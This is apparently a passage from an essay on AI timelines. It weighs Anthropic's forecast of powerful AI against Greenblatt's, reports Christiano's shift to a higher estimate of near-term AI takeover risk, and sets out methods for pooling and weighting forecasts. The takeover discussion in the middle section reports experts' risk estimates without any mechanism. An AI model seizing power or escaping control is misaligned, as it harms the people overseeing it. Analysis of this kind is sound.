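| February 2027 | virtually all AI research | |
| March 2027 | powerful AI | |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this, with December 2026 looking like March in the timeline. METR's trend implied a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, and Greenblatt guessed that the horizon on real tasks inside an AI company was half as long as on METR's tasks.

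Greenblatt considered several arguments that progress could be faster. AI might speed up its own development early, but Greenblatt calculated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up overall progress by only 70%. A breakthrough might push progress above the trend, but such breakthroughs in automating software seemed to happen roughly once a decade. Greenblatt had more sympathy for the argument that AI could barely work as a software agent 18 months earlier and was now decent at it, so another 18 months might be enough to gain the remaining skills, though the last few could take a long time. Even if AI fully automated engineering by the end of 2026, Greenblatt would have put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 below 50%.

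Greenblatt also said in advance how AI progress would change the forecast. If AI kept to the timeline through June 2026, Greenblatt would raise the 6% estimate to about 15%. If progress was faster than Greenblatt expected but fell short of the timeline, Greenblatt would move to earlier dates and Anthropic should probably move to later ones.

### The forecast in December 2026

The last of these cases is roughly what happened. In METR's November tests, the best model could finish tasks that take people about a working week. Halving 40 hours, as Greenblatt does, gives two and a half working days, a level AI reaches in April in the compressed timeline. On this measure, AI is about seven months behind the pace required for Anthropic's forecast. Greenblatt's forecast of about a day was too low by a factor of 2.5, while the timeline's "many months" was too high by a factor of at least 25, if it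 means three months or more. Greenblatt also expected AI companies' yearly revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that in July 2026.

Judged by its staff's reports of how much faster they code, however, Anthropic would be ahead of the timeline. They reported a fourfold speed-up in April and, informally, about a twelvefold one by autumn. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.75 times by the end of 2026, close to the timeline's figure for March. Whether the forecast looks nearly right or badly late therefore depends on how much one trusts people's impressions of their own productivity.

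AI now meets part of the definition. It proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it writes large programs from scratch. But in October it still couldn't do the most important parts of model training on its own, and it does many office jobs badly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander says an AI with such "spiky" skills could beat experts at one contest and be an idiot at something else.

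Anthropic's leaders have begun to describe the speed of AI progress as a danger. In September 2026 Amodei called "exponential" growth a warning sign and a reason to slow down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as wanting "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability. In October Clark told an IMF audience that the singularity, the point at which AI makes progress too fast for people to follow, had begun. If companies do slow down and the forecast has not come true by July 2027, the miss will be weaker evidence about Amodei's judgement, because he will have helped to cause it.

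A probability of 10–20% by the end of June 2027 seems reasonable. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AI as good as top experts by the end of 2027 at 35–65%, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and most of that probability likely falls in the second half of the year. So Greenblatt's 6% now looks somewhat low, and 50% looks much too high.

### What makes one opinion informative

The best reason to listen to Amodei and Clark is their private evidence. They see models before release and know how their researchers spend their time. Some of this evidence is less useful than it sounds. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 477* that Anthropic's researchers write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. But Greenblatt had already noted that in 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the company's committed code, staff put their own speed-up at only 20–40%.

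A forecaster's expertise has to match the question. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI with more computing power and training. That work is about how models improve, but guessing when a company could run without human researchers also requires knowing which parts of the research are hard to automate. Greenblatt had spent months watching agents fail at those parts.

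Both men have made inaccurate forecasts. Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, but Greenblatt judged that this had not happened. Greenblatt's own 2025 forecasts underestimated progress in 2026. Under Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months, Anthropic's two-year forecast would come true between early 2027 and early 2031.

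Incentives matter through a likelihood ratio. Suppose an outsider gives powerful AI by some date a 20% chance, and thinks a chief executive would say "we expect it soon" 90% of the time if it is coming and 60% of the time if it isn't, since the claim attracts investors either way. The statement then has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the 20% only to 27%. A call to slow down could cost the company money, so the executive might make it 40% of the time if powerful AI is coming and 10% if it isn't. That ratio is four, and the 20% becomes 50%. (The inputs are invented, and a company in the lead might have selfish reasons to want everyone to slow down.)

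Finally, a view deserves more weight if its holder formed it independently. Amodei and Clark run the same company and see the same data, so their agreement is closer to one opinion than two. Greenblatt's analysis drew on comments from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, which probably improved it but made it less useful as a check on their forecasts.

### Christiano changes his mind

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced a much larger shift in November 2026. An earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, summarised his forecast as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November, four days after METR's report on Anthropic, by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".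 A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and the risk of a takeover in that year at nearer 10% than 1%.

If the earlier 15% was spread evenly over seven years, each year had about a 2% chance. Going from 2% to one third multiplies the odds by more than twenty. The two forecasts may refer to different milestones, and he assumes no slowdown. A 25% chance of a slowdown that rules out superintelligence within the year would lower his one third to 25%. Even so, no single event that autumn seems strong enough to justify the change, so much of it must have built up over the years in between.

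The evidence he cited was public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and to METR's finding. He stressed that he spoke as a private citizen and not for the board, so listeners should treat the number as a skilled judgement about public evidence and shouldn't assume that it reflects confidential information.

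Christiano's incentives are mixed but mostly favour taking him seriously. He wants AI companies, including the one on whose board he sits, to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks will take at least months. But his research field gets more attention if the danger is close. He has underestimated AI before, giving it an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, except for the timing. That makes the change in his forecast easier to interpret, because evidence about speed seems to have moved the dates while the rest of his view stayed the same.

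### Counting the same evidence twice

The mathematician Olle Häggström was already moving his own dates earlier because of "recent events" when he heard the interview. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says that the interview reinforced this shift, since Christiano's words "carry considerable weight". But Christiano was partly reacting to the same events. Häggström could reasonably move his dates a little further because Christiano is a better judge of those events. If he treated the interview as new evidence, he would be counting METR's report and the theorems twice.

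An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. Adjusting it for other people's views gives an all-things-considered view. People should act on their all-things-considered views, but independent impressions are safer for others to combine.

Suppose everyone starts at 20%, and three researchers each find a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of two. Each researcher's independent impression is then 33%. A reader who knows all this can double the starting odds of 1 to 4 three times, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%.

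Now suppose the researchers talk first, and each reports an all-things-considered 67%. A reader who mistakes these for independent impressions will think each researcher has evidence with a ratio of eight. Multiplying by eight three times gives odds of 128 to 1, or more than 99%, from the same three facts. Simple averaging gives the correct 67% here, because each report already includes all three facts. It would fail on the independent impressions, since three reports of 33% average to 33% even though the combined evidence supports 67%.

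AGI forecasters rarely make the distinction easy to draw. Lifland and colleagues at least label their published figures all-things-considered, so readers know not to multiply them. Kokotajlo adjusted one of his inputs in August out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, so averaging the three forecasters gives Lifland and Greenblatt some extra weight. Mowshowitz groups the new forecasts of Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project as responses to the METR report, and adding up all three would count that report several times.

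### Averages, odds and weights

The simplest pool is a weighted average of probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, Anthropic's assumed 50% and Greenblatt's 6% average 28%.

A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability becomes odds, Oᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and the pooled odds are

O = O₁^w₁ × O₂^w₂ × … × Oₙ^wₙ

Here the odds are 1 and 0.064. The square root of their product is 0.25, which gives a probability of 20%. This method gives more weight to extreme forecasts. If Greenblatt had said 0.1%, the ordinary average would still be 25%, but the geometric average would fall to 3%, and a single forecast of zero would make the combined forecast zero. The geometric average suits forecasters whose confidence rests on evidence, while the ordinary average is safer when someone may just be stubborn.

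The two methods also respond differently to news. Suppose both forecasters see evidence that is three times as probable if powerful AI is coming by early 2027 as if it isn't, and move to 75% and 16%. The geometric pool's odds also triple, giving 43% whether one pools before or after the news. The ordinary average gives 54% if one pools before the news and 46% if one pools after. The results differ because the forecaster at 50% had thought the news more likely and should therefore have gained weight, which averaging afterwards with the original weights ignores.

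The rule for changing them is Bayes' rule with people in place of hypotheses. When an event E occurs,

new wᵢ = wᵢ × pᵢ(E) / [w₁ × p₁(E) + … + wₙ × pₙ(E)]

where pᵢ(E) is the probability that person i gave to E beforehand. Suppose two people start with equal weights, and one gave 30% and the other 5% to an event that then happened. Their new weights are 0.30/0.35 and 0.05/0.35, or about 0.86 and 0.14. If they now give 40% and 10% to AGI by some date, the pool is no longer 25% but 36%.

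Under this rule, one failed forecast shifts the weights only moderately. Suppose Anthropic and Greenblatt start with equal weights. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, Anthropic's weight falls to 0.35 and Greenblatt's rises to 0.65, because Anthropic's 50% forecast implies a probability of 0.50 for that outcome and Greenblatt's 6% forecast implies 0.94. If it has arrived, Anthropic's weight rises to 0.89 and Greenblatt's falls to 0.11. Greenblatt also warned against updating too hard on one failed forecast, and asked mainly that the people who made it admit the failure. If Anthropic's wording is read as 25% instead, a miss leaves the weights at 0.44 and 0.56, so vague wording can reduce the penalty for a failed forecast.

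The rule gives the wrong weights when someone treats related questions as independent. Suppose the two people answered five questions about different benchmarks, one giving 30% each time and the other 5%, and all five events happened. Multiplying the five ratios of six together gives 7,776 to 1, so the weight on the less accurate person falls almost to zero. But one strong model may have caused all five events. If one person gave such a model a 30% chance and the other 5%, and both knew that it would pass every test, then the ratio is still six and the weights should be 0.86 and 0.14.

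Most cases lie in between. A rough correction borrowed from statistics treats n questions with average correlation r as

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones. With five questions and a correlation of 0.8, this is about 1.2 questions. Raising the ratio of six to the power 1.2 gives weights of about 0.89 and 0.11. The correlation is itself a guess, but almost any sensible guess does less harm than assuming zero.

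### Whether to defer

One reason to defer to a broad pool of forecasters is that individuals can't see some of the errors in their own work. Cotra's growth rate for algorithms looked reasonable to her, and averaging over many forecasters would have reduced its influence. Taking the median also improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament. Someone who departs from the pool needs a reason to think their judgment is better than that of its members, most of whom think the same about their own.

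Averaging cancels only the errors that people don't share. If each person's error has variance V and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n people has an error variance of

V × [r + (1 − r)/n]

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten people's forecasts reduces the typical error by 26% compared with one person's, and averaging a hundred reduces it by only 29%. Most groups of forecasters since 2022 have erred in the same direction, and a larger panel would not have fixed that.

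Expertise in a nearby subject doesn't guarantee a sensible view either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once told Yudkowsky that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson says he was wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might change civilisation within a decade. Deferring to a pool of experts would have brought in people with earlier dates, but the pool would still have included Aaronson, and nobody knew at the time that his view should get little weight.

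Deference also makes a pooled forecast slower to respond to new evidence. Suppose the consensus date is 2050, and new evidence moves everyone's independent impression to 2035. If they all report a date halfway between their own impression and the last published consensus, the next survey gives mid-2042, the one after that late 2038, and the third almost 2037. With one survey a year, the consensus after three years is still nearly two years later than everyone's independent impression.

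People who rely on their own models face the opposite danger. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi, the AI researcher Abram Demski admits that his views depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median forecast for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with Tsvi and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. Tsvi told him to "argue or update", meaning he should either answer the objection or change his forecast. This is better than drifting, but it rewards whoever argues best that day. Events can settle points that argument leaves open. Demski conceded in the debate that language models usually failed when he asked them to prove a new theorem, and by autumn 2026 that objection no longer held.

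An advantage of an individual's model over a pool of forecasts is that its owner can say what would change it. In 2025, Greenblatt wrote down what to believe depending on how things looked in June 2026, so anyone could later check whether the revision followed the plan. A panel's median comes with no such plan because it isn't derived from a single set of reasons.

The choice is less stark if forecasters write down an independent impression before they talk to anyone or read the latest survey, and then publish it beside their all-things-considered view. Demski could then have seen how much of each swing came from a new argument and how much from being around different people. Readers could pool the independent impressions, while forecasters could still act on their all-things-considered views.
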